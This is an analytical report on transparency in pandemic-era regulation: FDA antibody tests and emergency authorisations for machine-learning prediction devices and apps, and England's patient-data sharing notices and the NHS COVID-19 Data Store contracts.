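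Even a test that met both thresholds could mislead individuals. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had the virus. The test finds 45 of them but also gives a positive result to about 48 of the 950 who have not, so more than half of the positive results are wrong. Shah and Shuren made the same point in general terms when they announced the new policy. These errors matter less to a researcher estimating how many people in a city have had COVID-19, because she can correct for them statistically. But to do that she has to know the error rates, which the March policy did not require test makers to publish.

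After the reversal, companies could keep selling their tests while the FDA reviewed their applications. By 1 February 2021 the agency had removed 225 tests from its list, sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 firms on import alert, which lets officials detain their products at the border. By July it had removed 268 tests. Some of these may have been accurate, because the FDA also removed tests whose makers had failed to apply. The Inspector General provided a better guide to quality, finding that two-thirds of the EUA requests for antibody tests that a government laboratory had evaluated lacked adequate performance data.

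In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2021, Shuren, who headed the device centre, and Stenzel called the March policy "flawed". They wrote that, in hindsight, they would not have let antibody tests onto the market without review, even with the limits they had set. They partly blamed officials who had promoted the tests as a way to reopen the economy, and insurance coverage for uses that science did not support, but accepted that their policy "allowed it to happen". Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) reprints much of their article.

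They proposed review before sale, supported by a government laboratory ready to check tests before the next outbreak. They also asked for better and faster information for everyone involved in an emergency, but did not propose that makers of unreviewed tests be required to publish their data.

### The government's own evaluations

In April 2020 the FDA and other agencies arranged for the National Cancer Institute (NCI) to evaluate antibody tests at a federal laboratory in Frederick, Maryland. Manufacturers supplied the kits. The laboratory ran each one on the same panel of 110 frozen blood samples, 30 with antibodies to the virus and 80 without, and sent the results to the FDA. Shuren and Stenzel wrote that the federal government had never before tested products itself to inform the agency's authorisations.

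By 4 May the NCI had given the FDA data on 13 kits. The FDA published the results for one of them that day. It released four more on 4 June, according to an agency press release that the River Cities' Reader (2020) reprinted. Between those dates, it published accuracy figures for the 12 antibody tests it had authorised. Most of those figures presumably came from the manufacturers, because independent data were public for only one kit, although the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *FDA publishes first validation results of COVID-19 serology tests* (2020) described them as independent evaluations.

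The FDA deliberately held back each test's results until it had decided what to do about the test. The CDC informed laboratories in *FDA Posts Information from Independent Evaluations of COVID-19 Serological Tests* (2020) that the new web page covered only tests that the FDA had authorised, refused or removed. The delay had some justification, because a laboratory can make mistakes and a maker should have a chance to answer before a bad result ruins its business. But the results were most useful to buyers while the FDA was still undecided, when the test was on sale and no official would say whether it worked. Once the FDA had removed a test from its list, buyers could tell from the removal alone not to order it.

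Publication came too late for anyone who bought a test in March or April. The first independent result appeared on the day the FDA ended the policy, seven weeks after it began. But hospitals choosing a test that summer could compare results from the same panel of samples. They could also see why, on 16 June, the FDA revoked the EUA of a Chembio test that had performed poorly at the NCI. The FDA had authorised that test on the company's evidence, so independent testing also revealed a mistake in the agency's own review.

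The evaluations could easily identify a test as bad as Laredo's, but the panel was too small to reliably separate a good test from an excellent one. A test that got all 80 negative samples right could still have a true specificity of about 95 per cent, the lower end of the usual confidence interval. In the example of 1,000 people, that specificity would produce nearly 50 false positives, whereas perfect specificity would produce none. West and colleagues found in 2021 that some authorised tests still lacked public data from the manufacturer, the NCI or both.

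### The tests still waiting in 2021

The antibody episode was the worst part of a wider practice of allowing tests to be sold before review. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that more than 400 COVID-19 tests and collection devices had EUAs by the end of 2021. It also reports that on 30 September 2021 the FDA was exercising enforcement discretion over 370 tests whose EUA applications it had received but not yet reviewed. Laboratories had developed 285 of these tests, and companies the other 85.

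The FDA did not know how many of the 370 unreviewed tests on its lists were in use, because it did not track whether anyone was making, selling or using them. The GAO looked at the websites of 25 commercial diagnostic tests on the lists, and at least five appeared to be on sale. In November 2021, 65 per cent of the commercial diagnostic tests on a list had been there for a year or more. One antibody test had spent 359 days on a list before the FDA declined to authorise it.

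Part of the reason was the volume of requests. The FDA received nearly 3,400 EUA requests for tests between February 2020 and December 2021, and its average review time rose from 3 days to 65. Political intervention also disrupted reviews. In August 2020 the health department announced that laboratories did not need EUAs for tests they had developed themselves, and in October the FDA stopped reviewing such tests. The department told the FDA to resume reviewing them in November, and withdrew the August policy a year later.

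The evidence about the laboratories' tests is limited and mixed. The FDA examined the first 125 EUA requests from laboratories and found design or validation problems in 82. Gibbs and Javitt object that a "problem" could mean missing paperwork rather than an inaccurate test. The GAO reports that the FDA worked with laboratories to correct the problems and eventually refused only several of the requests. A person tested by one of these laboratories could not tell from the total whether her test was among the 82, or how serious any problem was.

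Reports of problems after sale did little to make up for the lack of review beforehand. By the end of 2021 the FDA had received 18,432 reports of problems with COVID-19 tests, including false results. That was few compared with the hundreds of millions of tests Americans had taken, but people rarely discover that a result was false, and those who do may not report it. Only five of the reports identified by September 2021 concerned unauthorised tests. FDA officials suggested this was because few people were using them. The GAO's explanation was that, until November 2021, the FDA had not clearly told the developers of these tests that they had to report problems.

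That month the FDA stopped adding tests to the lists and began removing those already listed. Officials told GAO auditors that they had believed since the autumn of 2020, about a year before the change, that the risks of unreviewed tests were starting to outweigh the benefits. The GAO recommended that the FDA decide in advance when to begin and end such a policy in future emergencies. The FDA agreed and published a draft in May 2024, which the GAO considered a partial response. It issued guidance on unreviewed tests in September 2025.

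### Innova in Britain

In Britain, by contrast, the government that bought a rapid diagnostic test from the Californian company Innova also evaluated it and published the results. In December 2020 the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, granted an exceptional use authorisation that let people without symptoms test themselves with it. By then, unfavourable preliminary results from a mass-testing pilot in Liverpool were already public.

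In the full analysis, published in the *BMJ* in 2021, García-Fiñana and colleagues compared the Innova test with laboratory PCR tests, which detect the virus's genes, in 5,504 people without symptoms. Innova found 28 of the 70 infections that PCR detected, or 40 per cent, and gave a false positive to only 3 of the other 5,434 people. It found 10 of the 11 people with the most virus in their samples, who were probably the most infectious. British scientists argued fiercely over whether this was good enough. Supporters stressed that the test found infectious people who would otherwise have gone about their business, while critics worried that negative results would falsely reassure infected people. Both sides used the same public figures, which Laredo's officials never had.

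On 10 June 2021 the FDA told Americans to stop using the Innova test, which it had never authorised. It said some of the company's labels made claims that did not match its clinical studies, and that data in its EUA application were identical to data from other manufacturers. A week later the MHRA reviewed the matter and extended the British authorisation. It could do so because Britain had its own field results and did not have to rely on the company's. Outsiders could check the most important part of the evidence, whether or not the MHRA made the right decision.

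### What disclosure could have added

Stricter review would have kept the worst antibody tests off the market, and requiring manufacturers to publish their data would have been a weak substitute. Laredo's supplier disclosed a figure that was wrong. MedTech Dive, citing Shuren and Stenzel's article, reported that false claims and falsified data were much more common among antibody tests than among diagnostic tests. A company willing to falsify the data it gave the FDA would presumably also falsify the data it published.

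A duty to publish the whole validation study would be harder to satisfy with an invented number, because the maker would have to report how many samples it had used, where they came from and which ones the test got wrong. Some sellers would have had nothing to publish, and buyers could have avoided them. Shah and Shuren mention several laboratories that ran their own checks on commercial tests before using them. Such laboratories could have used published studies to decide what to check first. Publishing would have added very little work for honest manufacturers, because the FDA already expected them to have done the studies.

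The case for disclosure is strongest while a product is waiting for review. If the FDA reviewed every test in three days, its average in March 2020, a buyer could wait for the decision. By December 2021, reviews of antibody tests took 101 days on average. A duty that began with the notification would have covered that whole period, and it could have applied to the government's results too. For example, the FDA might have given each manufacturer a week to respond to the NCI's findings and then published them as provisional.

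Stricter review and better information for buyers would not have helped people who had already received a result from a bad test. Someone who wrongly believed she had antibodies might have taken risks she would otherwise have avoided. When a laboratory's own diagnostic test failed review, the FDA expected the laboratory to issue corrected reports so that patients would learn their earlier results might be wrong. The March policy set no such expectation for antibody tests. When the FDA removed a test from its list, it posted the removal on its website, but a patient would find it only if she knew the test's name and thought to look.

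## Prediction software, screening devices and mental health apps, 2020 to 2023

The FDA checked prediction software more carefully than it had antibody tests. Between May 2020 and March 2021 it authorised four products built on machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in past patients' data that go with a disease or complication. FDA staff reviewed evidence for each product before anyone could use it, and the makers had to post labels and fact sheets with accuracy figures on their websites. Buyers therefore had much of the information that Laredo's officials had lacked. The public has learned far less about how the products performed in use.

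### The four products

| Product and first EUA | What it predicts or detects | Evidence in the FDA's letter | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELEFT, May 2020 | A weakly pumping heart, from an electrocardiogram | Past records and a forward-looking study, without results | 40.8% |
| CLEWICU, May 2020 | An intensive-care patient's need for a breathing tube, or for drugs to support the circulation, within eight hours | Past records and usability tests, without results | 4.7% (breathing), 18.5% (circulation) |
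| COViage, September 2020 | The same two needs in a COVID-19 patient, at any time during the hospital stay | Past records from three hospitals, without results | 18.6% (breathing), 20.5% (circulation) |
| Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, March 2021 | Signs in the pulse that may go with infection, in people without symptoms | Two studies, with results | 75.6% (hospital study) |

The last column comes from the labels and fact sheets. Readers can't use it to rank the products, because the share of correct alerts depends on how common the problem is as well as on how good the software is. Few intensive-care patients need a breathing tube in any given eight hours, so most alerts will be wrong even if the software is good.

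CLEWICU's developers trained it on patients treated in Massachusetts between 2006 and 2017, and tested it on patients in another hospital system between December 2019 and March 2020. None of these patients had COVID-19, as the FDA told doctors in the fact sheet, so the evidence was weakest for patients with the disease that justified the emergency permission. In its letter of 26 May 2020, the FDA decided that hospitals could not feasibly limit the software to COVID-19 patients, and let them use it for any adult in intensive care.

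An alert that is right one time in twenty may still help if the patients it flags are at several times the usual risk. Doctors could not check this from the fact sheet, because it left out how often patients needed a breathing tube and how many alerts a unit should expect in a day.

A week after the authorisation, CLEW Medical told the FDA that it had corrected its validation results. On 30 June the FDA agreed to new versions of two tables in the fact sheet and four in the instructions. Its letter omits both the old and new figures and does not explain the error. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, had reported that 5.5 per cent of the breathing alerts and 19 per cent of the circulation alerts were correct. If those were the original figures, as seems likely, the correction was small, but a reader needs that earlier article to work this out.

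ELEFT had much more data behind it. Eko Devices obtained the first authorisation, and the FDA reissued it to Anumana in March 2023. Anumana's *Instructions for Use ECG Low Ejection Fraction Tool (ELEFT)* (2023) reports results for 52,870 patients who had both an electrocardiogram and a heart ultrasound within two weeks. The software detected 83.3 per cent of the weak hearts and correctly cleared 84.9 per cent of the others. *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, published by Attia and colleagues in January 2019, tested a Mayo Clinic algorithm on exactly the same number of patients, so Anumana's data probably predate the virus. That matters less for ELEFT than for software that predicts the course of COVID-19, since a weak heart is much the same condition with or without an infection. But the instructions do not give separate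 results for COVID-19 patients, the only people for whom the FDA had authorised the tool.

### The COViage letter and its label

Dascena, a company in San Francisco, designed COViage to take seven items from a patient's electronic record: age, gender, heart rate, temperature, breathing rate, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. When the record contained all seven, the software ran a single time and marked the patient "High Risk" or "Not High Risk" for the rest of the stay. Doctors could not rerun it or change the threshold.

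In its letter of 24 September 2020, the FDA wrote that Dascena had validated the software on existing records of patients admitted to three hospitals between 1 March and 3 June. The FDA didn't name the hospitals or give the number of patients or any measure of accuracy, but it concluded that the software "may be effective". Leaving out these details was lawful because section 564 makes the data summary optional.

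According to the *COViage Instructions for Use*, for circulation problems the software identified 70.8 per cent of the patients who later needed drugs and correctly ruled out 53.2 per cent of those who did not. For breathing problems, the corresponding figures were 72.0 and 50.9 per cent.

The instructions do not give the number of patients either, but a reader can infer it from the percentages and their margins of error. The circulation figures all fit a group of 165 patients, 24 of whom needed the drugs. The software would have flagged 17 of those 24 and 66 of the other 141. The breathing figures fit a group of 186 patients, 25 of whom went on a ventilator.

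On these numbers, COViage labelled about half of all patients high risk. About 20 per cent of the patients it flagged for circulation problems went on to need the drugs, compared with about 15 per cent of the whole group and 9 per cent of those it marked "Not High Risk". The label was therefore only slightly informative, and with so few cases even that is uncertain. The published range for the share of cases caught is 53 to 89 per cent. At 53 per cent, the software would have flagged patients who got worse hardly more often than patients who did not.

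The FDA told doctors in a fact sheet that the risk of missing a patient was low, because COViage "does not deliver negative alerts". But the sample report in the agency's letter shows a patient marked "Not High Risk", and according to the reconstructed figures, the software put 7 of the 24 circulation cases in that category. The FDA's *Fact Sheet for Patients* (2020) was less detailed. It told patients that the hospital was using the software, that they could refuse it, and that its predictions might be wrong, but not how often.

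Press coverage was more flattering. HospiMedica's *COVID 19 machine learning algorithm secures FDA emergency use authorization* reported an "area under the curve" of 87 per cent, against 64 per cent for an existing bedside score. This is the chance that the software gives a higher risk to a random patient who will need a ventilator than to a random patient who will not. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the 87 per cent concerned ventilation 24 hours after the prediction, while the label covered the whole stay. A hospital manager who read only the article would have expected a much better product than the label describes.

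### What a red light meant

The Tiger Tech monitor is an armband with two light sensors and a small processor. A person who has just passed a temperature check sits still for three to five minutes while the armband records the pulse in the upper arm. The software looks for features associated with blood that clots too easily, a common problem in COVID-19. A red light means it found them, green means it didn't, and blue means the reading was inconclusive. Cancer, sepsis and severe allergic reactions can also produce a red light.

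This time, on 19 March 2021, the FDA put the results in its letter. In a hospital study, researchers tested 467 people without symptoms with both the armband and PCR. The armband gave a red light to 98.6 per cent of the 69 people with a positive PCR test (the *positive percent agreement*) and a green light to 94.5 per cent of the 398 with a negative test (the *negative percent agreement*). The FDA's *Fact Sheet for Users* (2021) reports that the armband missed one infected person and gave 22 uninfected people a red light.

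These are impressive percentages, but a school or stadium would need to know how likely it is that someone who gets a red light at the door is infected, and the percentages don't show that. Suppose 10,000 people are screened and 1 per cent of them, or 100, have the virus.

1. The armband gives a red light to 98.6 per cent of the 100 infected people, or about 99.
2. It also gives a red light to 5.5 per cent of the 9,900 uninfected people, or about 545.
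3. Of roughly 644 red lights, 99 are right. That is about 15 per cent.

In the hospital study, by contrast, 68 of the 90 red lights were correct, because about 15 per cent of the participants had the virus. The green lights would be more reliable at the stadium door, where more than 9,300 people would get one and only one or two of them would be infected.

The FDA warned users that the armband would incorrectly show a red light "about 6 out of 100 times" in people without the virus. That is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that 6 in every 100 red lights are wrong. In the example, 85 in every 100 are wrong. The armband could still be useful. The FDA wanted people with a red light treated like people with a fever, who might have to quarantine or take a proper test. A school might accept several hundred unnecessary tests to find 99 infected people whom the thermometer had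 missed. But to decide, the head teacher would need to know that only 15 per cent of red lights were correct, and would have had to calculate that figure.

The calculation also assumes that the hospital results hold elsewhere. The second study took place in a school, where the armband correctly classified all 7 people with the virus and all 412 without it. Because there were only seven cases, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of infected people the armband detects is wide, from 59 to 100 per cent. A device that detected only 59 per cent of infections would still have a 2.5 per cent chance of detecting all seven.

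None of the 412 uninfected people had a wrong red light, although about 23 would be expected at the hospital's error rate. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. People at a school may have fewer of the other illnesses that set off the armband, or the two studies may have differed in some way that the FDA did not describe. If the error rate in schools is below 1 per cent, as the school results suggest, more than half of the red lights in the example would be right.

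The agency's press release, *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* (FDA, 2021), states that the school study "showed similar performance". It gives the number of infected people in the hospital study but not in the school study, which had seven. Tiger Tech was even less careful in its own announcement, *FDA Grants Emergency Use Authorization to Tiger Tech's COVID screening device* (2021). Six days after the authorisation, the company called it "a first of its kind approval", although the FDA's letter required promotional material to state clearly that the agency had neither cleared nor approved the device.

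A later study of a different system that also used only the pulse signal gave some reason to doubt that the results would hold up. *COVID-19 Detection Using Photoplethysmography and Neural Networks* reported that the system detected 75 per cent of COVID-19 patients and correctly cleared 81 per cent of the others. At those rates, only about 4 per cent of the red lights in the example would be correct.

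### The follow-up study

The FDA evidently thought more evidence was needed, because it required Tiger Tech to compare the armband with same-day PCR tests in 100 consecutive people who got a red light and 1,000 consecutive people who got a green light, "to confirm the performance of the device in real-world settings". The first batch of results was due six months after the company began distributing the armband, the second at nine months and the rest at twelve.

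This was a sensible design. A hundred red lights would have shown directly how often they were right in ordinary use. A thousand green lights would have tested whether the armband missed infected people. If 1 per cent of people were infected and the armband caught only 59 per cent of them, the study should have found four or five infected people among the green lights. An armband as good as the one in the hospital study would probably have missed nobody. If red lights were as common as in the example, Tiger Tech would have needed to screen only about 1,600 people to reach both totals.

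The company had to send the results to the FDA, but the letter does not require either of them to publish anything, and no report of the study seems to have appeared in the medical literature. Tiger Tech may still have done the study and met every deadline. Or it may have sold few armbands or none, in which case the deadlines, which were counted from the start of distribution, would have come later or not at all. An outsider can't tell which happened, although the FDA presumably can.

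Unlike with peramivir, the FDA planned the data collection in advance, with sample sizes and dates, but it did not require the company to publish the results. One more sentence in the letter would have done so, and it would have added almost no work, since the company already had to write up the results for the agency.

The other three letters contain no such study. CLEW Medical, Dascena and Anumana had to pass on reports of adverse events to the FDA, keep records of which hospitals had the software, and let the agency inspect those records. Hospitals had to report adverse events and keep records of use. Adverse event reports are a particularly weak source for software, because when a patient deteriorates without an alert, doctors will usually attribute it to the disease and not report the missing alert.

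The FDA also waived rules that would have left a record. For CLEWICU, COViage and the armband, it suspended the quality system requirements, under which a manufacturer must document its design, check changes to it and investigate complaints. The 2023 letter for ELEFT contains no such waiver. For CLEW Medical and Dascena, the FDA also waived the rules that ordinarily require device makers to register with the agency, list their products in its database, and report when they fix or withdraw a product to reduce a health risk.

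### The models that researchers published

Researchers also built hundreds of COVID-19 prediction models and described them in journals or preprints, where others could scrutinize them. Wynants and colleagues assessed the models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a *BMJ* review that they updated as new models appeared. The first version, in April 2020, covered 31 models. The reviewers rated every study at high risk of bias, meaning flaws in the methods probably made the models look more accurate than they would be with new patients.

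By the last update, in 2022, the reviewers had counted 731 new models or tests of existing ones. Of these, 606 predicted who would catch COVID-19 or how patients would fare. They judged 545 of the 606 to be at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. The most common fault was too few patients.

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19 using chest radiographs and CT scans* (2021), Roberts and colleagues found much the same for software that reads chest X-rays and CT scans. They started with 2,212 studies from the first nine months of 2020, assessed in detail the 62 that were documented well enough, and concluded that none of the 62 models was ready for use with patients. Some developers used X-rays of adults with COVID-19 but took their X-rays of people without it from a collection of images of children aged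 one to five. Software trained on these images may learn to tell children from adults instead of detecting COVID-19.

Most of these models were never used on hospital wards, which limited the harm their flaws did. But the reviews give a standard for judging products that had permission. The guidance for the checklist that Wynants and colleagues used recommends testing a model on at least 100 patients with the outcome. COViage seems to have had about 25 for each prediction. The armband's two studies included 69 and 7 infected people.

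The reviewers could find these faults because the researchers had described their methods, sometimes in enough detail to trace an image to its source. Nobody could have checked COViage this way from the FDA's letter and Dascena's instructions, which do not state how many patients took part. A company selling software under emergency permission therefore faced less outside criticism than an academic group that posted a preprint, although only the company's product was in use.

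### Mental health apps that nobody counted

The FDA went further with apps that treat psychiatric disorders, announcing enforcement discretion for them in April 2020, when many people could not see a therapist in person. *Advancing digital health* (2020) describes this as one of several temporary policies the agency adopted to support digital health during the pandemic.

Ordinarily, the maker of an app that delivers behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder sends the FDA a premarket notification. The rules for such apps require clinical data showing that the therapy is a valid treatment for the disorder and that it works when delivered by the app. Under the April policy, the maker could skip the notification, and the FDA would then not ask for the data. The maker could also skip registering the business, listing the app, giving it a device identifier, and reporting corrections and removals.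 The main limit was that the app should not create an "undue risk", which the maker judged for itself.

The policy had a reasonable justification. An app that teaches breathing exercises or sleep habits is unlikely to injure anyone, and in the spring of 2020 the alternative for many patients was no treatment. The more likely harm is that a depressed person spends months on an app that does not work and delays finding a treatment that does. Only clinical data can show how likely that is, and the policy removed the step at which developers would have provided them.

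The app policy also removed the means of counting the apps. Makers of antibody tests had to notify the FDA, but app makers did not have to do even that. Without notifications, registrations or listings, no public record shows how many apps relied on the policy, which disorders they claimed to treat or how many people used them. A researcher could search old press releases and app stores, but would find only the makers who had advertised that they relied on it.

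Akili, one of these companies, released EndeavorRx, a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, under the new policy in April 2020. Two months later the FDA authorised the game by an ordinary route and published an account of the evidence, so anyone can now check what the first users were getting. There is no such account for an app whose maker never applied. There is also none for an app whose application failed, because the FDA does not normally publish refusals.

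The policy ended in November 2023, when the FDA noted that its COVID-19 enforcement policies for devices were no longer in effect. The agency's transition guidance had already told makers to apply for ordinary permission or stop selling. An app could therefore have been on sale for three and a half years and then disappeared from the market. A form listing the app's name, the disorder and a link to any trial would have taken its maker an hour to fill in and let the FDA publish a list. Buyers may mistake such a list for an endorsement, as the antibody tests showed. Including a column for trial evidence, which would be blank for many apps, would make the list harder to misread.

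### What ordinary clearance added

Two of the four machine-learning products led to ordinary permission. CLEW Medical (2021) announced in February that the FDA had cleared CLEWICU to predict unstable circulation. The announcement mentions the breathing model only in connection with the emergency authorisation. The company therefore seems to have obtained clearance for the better of its two alerts, while the breathing alert, which was right less than 5 per cent of the time, kept only its emergency permission.

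ELEFT's regulatory path is hard to follow. The FDA received Anumana's application for a low ejection fraction algorithm on 5 September 2023 and cleared it on 28 September. A newer version followed in July 2025, but neither version carries the name ELEFT. Searching the agency's database for that name leads to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry for a different tool, which the FDA cleared in March 2024 for Eko, the original holder of the emergency authorisation. That tool uses heart sounds as well as the electrocardiogram, according to AccessGUDID's *ELEFT (Eko Low Ejection Fraction Tool)*, an entry in the government's device database.

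Clearance led to the release of new evidence. Dharma (2023), in *Anumana's ECG-AI LEF device receives clearance to detect LEF*, reported that Anumana had validated the algorithm in a study of 16,000 patients at several sites. When the FDA clears a device by this route, it normally publishes a summary written by the maker, although the maker may instead promise to supply the information on request. So the public can compare Anumana's later results with those on the emergency label.

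There is no known ordinary clearance for COViage or the armband. All four products were still on the FDA's list of miscellaneous emergency devices in March 2026. A listed product's authorisation is still in force, but the product may not have been sold for years.

When the FDA revokes an authorisation, its *Historical Information about Device Emergency Use Authorizations* links to the revocation letter, which gives the reasons. But a company that loses interest, runs out of money or discovers that its software does not work can stop selling it. The old label then stays online with its original accuracy figures, and the list does not show that sales have stopped. The products with the most disappointing results are probably the least likely to go on to clearance, so the public record will tend to favour the successes.

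The FDA's November 2020 promise to publish its scientific reviews covered drugs and vaccines, not devices. The agency's main page on emergency authorisations links to review documents for COVID-19 drugs but to none for COVID-19 devices.

Even so, matching ordinary practice would not have required much more disclosure for this kind of product. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Wu and colleagues examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market through ordinary routes between 2015 and 2020. Fifty-nine of the summaries did not give the number of patients in the evaluation, and all but four of the devices had been evaluated only in retrospective studies. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues looked at 692 such devices and found detailed performance results in the public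 documents of fewer than half.

By that standard, the armband's fact sheet was better than average because it gave raw counts of correct and incorrect results. A maker of prediction software could satisfy a parity duty with a document that contained as little information as COViage's instructions. The public would need the results of the follow-up study to know whether a red light at a school door was a useful sign of infection, and ordinary clearance would not normally have required Tiger Tech to publish them either.

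## Patient records, tracing apps and public contracts, 2020 to 2024

Governments relaxed the rules on patient records as well as on products. In March 2020 the British government told health bodies in England to share identifiable records for COVID-19 purposes without the usual consent or approval. That month it also brought in technology companies to analyse NHS data. It released their contracts ten weeks later, hours before campaigners were due to sue.

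### The patient information notices

Doctors owe their patients a duty of confidence under English common law, the law built up through judges' decisions. *The Health Service (Control of Patient Information) Regulations 2002* make exceptions to it. Regulation 3 lets health service staff, and public authorities that monitor infectious disease, use confidential records to track and control outbreaks. Regulation 4 makes this lawful despite the duty of confidence. Under regulation 3(4), the health secretary can also send an organisation a notice requiring it to process the records, which includes passing them on.

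The government began using this power on 20 March 2020. Mitchell (2021), in *COPI notices extended until March 2022*, describes the four notices it issued. One went to NHS England, which runs the health service, another went to NHS Digital, which held its national data, and a third covered family doctors, councils and the health department's agencies. The fourth required practices using two common computer systems to release records to UK Biobank, a large medical research project. The NHS England notice, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Notice under Regulation 3(4) of the Health Service Control of Patient Information* (2020), required NHS England to process records when the department or another eligible body asked, and only for a COVID-19 purpose.

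The notices made the biggest difference to research. Mitchell explains that before the pandemic, researchers who wanted identifiable records needed either the patients' consent or approval from the Health Research Authority, which regulates health research in England. In its *Extension of COVID-19 COPI Notice* (2020), the Authority told researchers they no longer had to apply for that approval if their work was about COVID-19.

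Organisations that shared records under a notice did not need the ordinary approval, and the regulations do not require a register of what they shared. Under the ordinary procedure, when the health secretary's approval lets one organisation pass records to another that will decide how to use them, he must enter the transfer in a register. The entry names the recipient and describes the information and the purpose. He must publish the entries, but only "to the extent to which he considers it appropriate".

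The rules imposed three weaker duties. The notices said organisations should keep a record of all the data they processed. Organisations also had to give the health secretary, as regulator, whatever information he needed for an audit, and tell anyone who asked what steps they had taken to comply with the regulations. A patient could use this last duty to ask a hospital how it was protecting her records, but not to get a list of everyone who had received them. The maximum penalty for breaking the rules was £5,000, and the minister who had issued the notices decided whether to impose it.

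The notices were due to expire on 30 September 2020. The government extended them four times, to March 2021, September 2021, March 2022 and 30 June 2022, and listed each extension on the Department of Health and Social Care's *Coronavirus (COVID-19): notification to organisations to share information* (2020). Anyone could therefore see that the government had relaxed the rule and for how long, but the permitted purposes were so broad that it was much harder to see what organisations were doing with the permission. The last general notice, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Coronavirus (COVID-19): notice under regulation 3(4)* (2022), gives a list of purposes that "includes but is not limited to" contact tracing, research, people's fitness to work, and the wider care that patients might need as an "indirect result" of the virus.

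NHS England's *COPI Notice Exit Guidance* (2022) told organisations to find another legal basis for using the records when the notices ran out, or stop using them. Those that continued had to inform the public of any change in the legal basis and update their privacy notices. Organisations also had to consider keeping records that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry might want to see. The guidance acknowledged that many organisations had used the notices for varied purposes, but it did not ask them to publish what they had done. The end of the notices was a good opportunity for disclosure, because any organisation that had followed its notice already had a record of the data it had processed and could have published the recipients and purposes from it without identifying any patients.

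The power stayed in use for longer in a narrower form. In May 2023 the Department of Health and Social Care's *Notice under Regulation 3(4) of the Health Service (Control of Patient Information)* (2023) extended a permission for OpenSAFELY until the end of June. Approved researchers use this system to analyse family doctors' records without seeing patients' names. The notice named the system, the two computer suppliers and the kind of researcher. The public would have learned far more from the 2020 notices if they had been as specific.

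### Ten weeks without the contracts

The largest known use of the notices was the NHS COVID-19 Data Store, which the government announced on 28 March 2020. NHSX, the unit then in charge of the health service's technology, explained the purpose in a blog post, *The power of data in a pandemic* (2020). The Data Store would combine figures that separate organisations kept in separate spreadsheets, so that officials could see where the virus was spreading and which hospitals were running out of beds or ventilators.

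NHSX named the companies involved. Microsoft hosted the data, and Amazon provided more computing infrastructure. Palantir, an American company known for its work for intelligence and immigration agencies, supplied Foundry, its software for combining data from different sources. Faculty, an artificial intelligence company in London, built dashboards and forecasts. NHSX was also exploring using Google's tools to collect hospital figures. NHSX promised openness, said that the data would be used only for COVID-19, and committed to closing the data store once the outbreak was contained. The companies would then have to destroy or return the data.

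The post did not include the contracts. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, asked for them on 3 April under the Freedom of Information Act, which ordinarily gives public bodies 20 working days to answer. Foxglove's *BREAKTHROUGH* gives its account of what followed. On 7 May, still without the documents, the group began a legal challenge with the news site openDemocracy. A week later the government said it was weighing the public interest in disclosure against the companies' commercial interests. It released the contracts on 5 June, hours before openDemocracy planned to go to court.

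The campaigners credit their own pressure for the release of the contracts, and the timing makes it hard to believe that the government was about to release them anyway. Understanding Patient Data, an organisation outside the dispute, agreed. Its *Data in the time of Covid 19* (2020), written eleven days after the release, says that the documents came out "only under threat of legal action" and calls this a missed opportunity to show that the health service deserved trust.

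### What the contracts showed

Palantir charged £1. Computer Weekly's *NHS Covid-19 datastore contracts published under pressure from privacy groups* puts Faculty's contract at £930,000. openDemocracy's *Under pressure, UK government releases NHS COVID data deals with big tech* puts it at more than £1 million, which is roughly £930,000 plus value added tax.

The £1 price made the deal look harmless, and may also have exempted it from the publication rules. Government policy at the time was to publish central government contracts worth more than £10,000, and the legal duty to publish a contract award notice started at £122,976. A threshold in pounds makes sense if the public's main interest is in government spending. Here the public had more interest in what Palantir could do with NHS data, and a contract nominally worth £1 can cover the records of millions of people.

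The most contentious terms concerned intellectual property. According to openDemocracy, the original contracts gave companies including Faculty and Palantir the rights to what they created during the work, including databases, and let them train their models on NHS data. Foxglove says that government lawyers admitted this in correspondence, but said an amendment to Faculty's contract had solved the problem. The government made that amendment after Foxglove first requested the documents, and did not release it with the rest. If the dates are right, Foxglove's request helped to improve the contract. openDemocracy's *Fresh concerns over privacy and profit in NHS COVID data deals*, published two weeks later, reports that Faculty would surrender its intellectual property to the NHS, while Palantir appeared to keep its own.

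This is consistent with NHSX's statement in March that Palantir could not pass on the data or use it for any wider purpose without permission. A company can be barred from reusing patients' records and still own the improvements it makes to its software while working with them. But the blog post gave readers no reason to suspect that Palantir might own such improvements, which could be worth a lot more than £1.

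According to openDemocracy, the announcement posted on 28 March originally said that all the data in the store was anonymous. After the requests for information, NHSX replaced that sentence with one saying the data was subject to strict controls. The version now online has the second wording. The contracts refer to *pseudonymised* rather than anonymous data, meaning that a code replaces the patient's name. Data protection law still treats such records as personal, because anyone who holds the key to the code, or who can match enough other details, may be able to identify the patient.

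### The data protection assessment

Data protection law requires an organisation to assess the risks before it begins any high-risk use of personal data. The health service had not yet released its assessment for the Data Store when the government said on 5 June that it would appear that day. It was public by 16 June, when Understanding Patient Data commented on it. Foxglove and openDemocracy had asked whether officials carried out the assessment before or after they awarded the contracts, but the documents released on 5 June did not establish which came first.

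A later version, NHS England's *Data Protection Impact Assessment NHS COVID-19 Data Store*, does not settle the question either, because its publication date is blank. It dates the project's start to 15 March 2020, five days before the notice it cites as a legal basis, although planning may have begun before any records moved. The document lists 35 kinds of data, from oxygen supplies and staff records to mental health and family doctors' data, and states that the list is incomplete. Only a small number of NHS staff could see identifiable records. Palantir had access to totals and to records without names.

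One question on the form is whether it would be appropriate to ask patients for their views. NHS England answered no, because the work had to start very quickly. That is a fair reason for not consulting anyone in March 2020, but it doesn't explain why patients had to wait until June to read the assessment, since publishing a finished document doesn't delay the emergency response.

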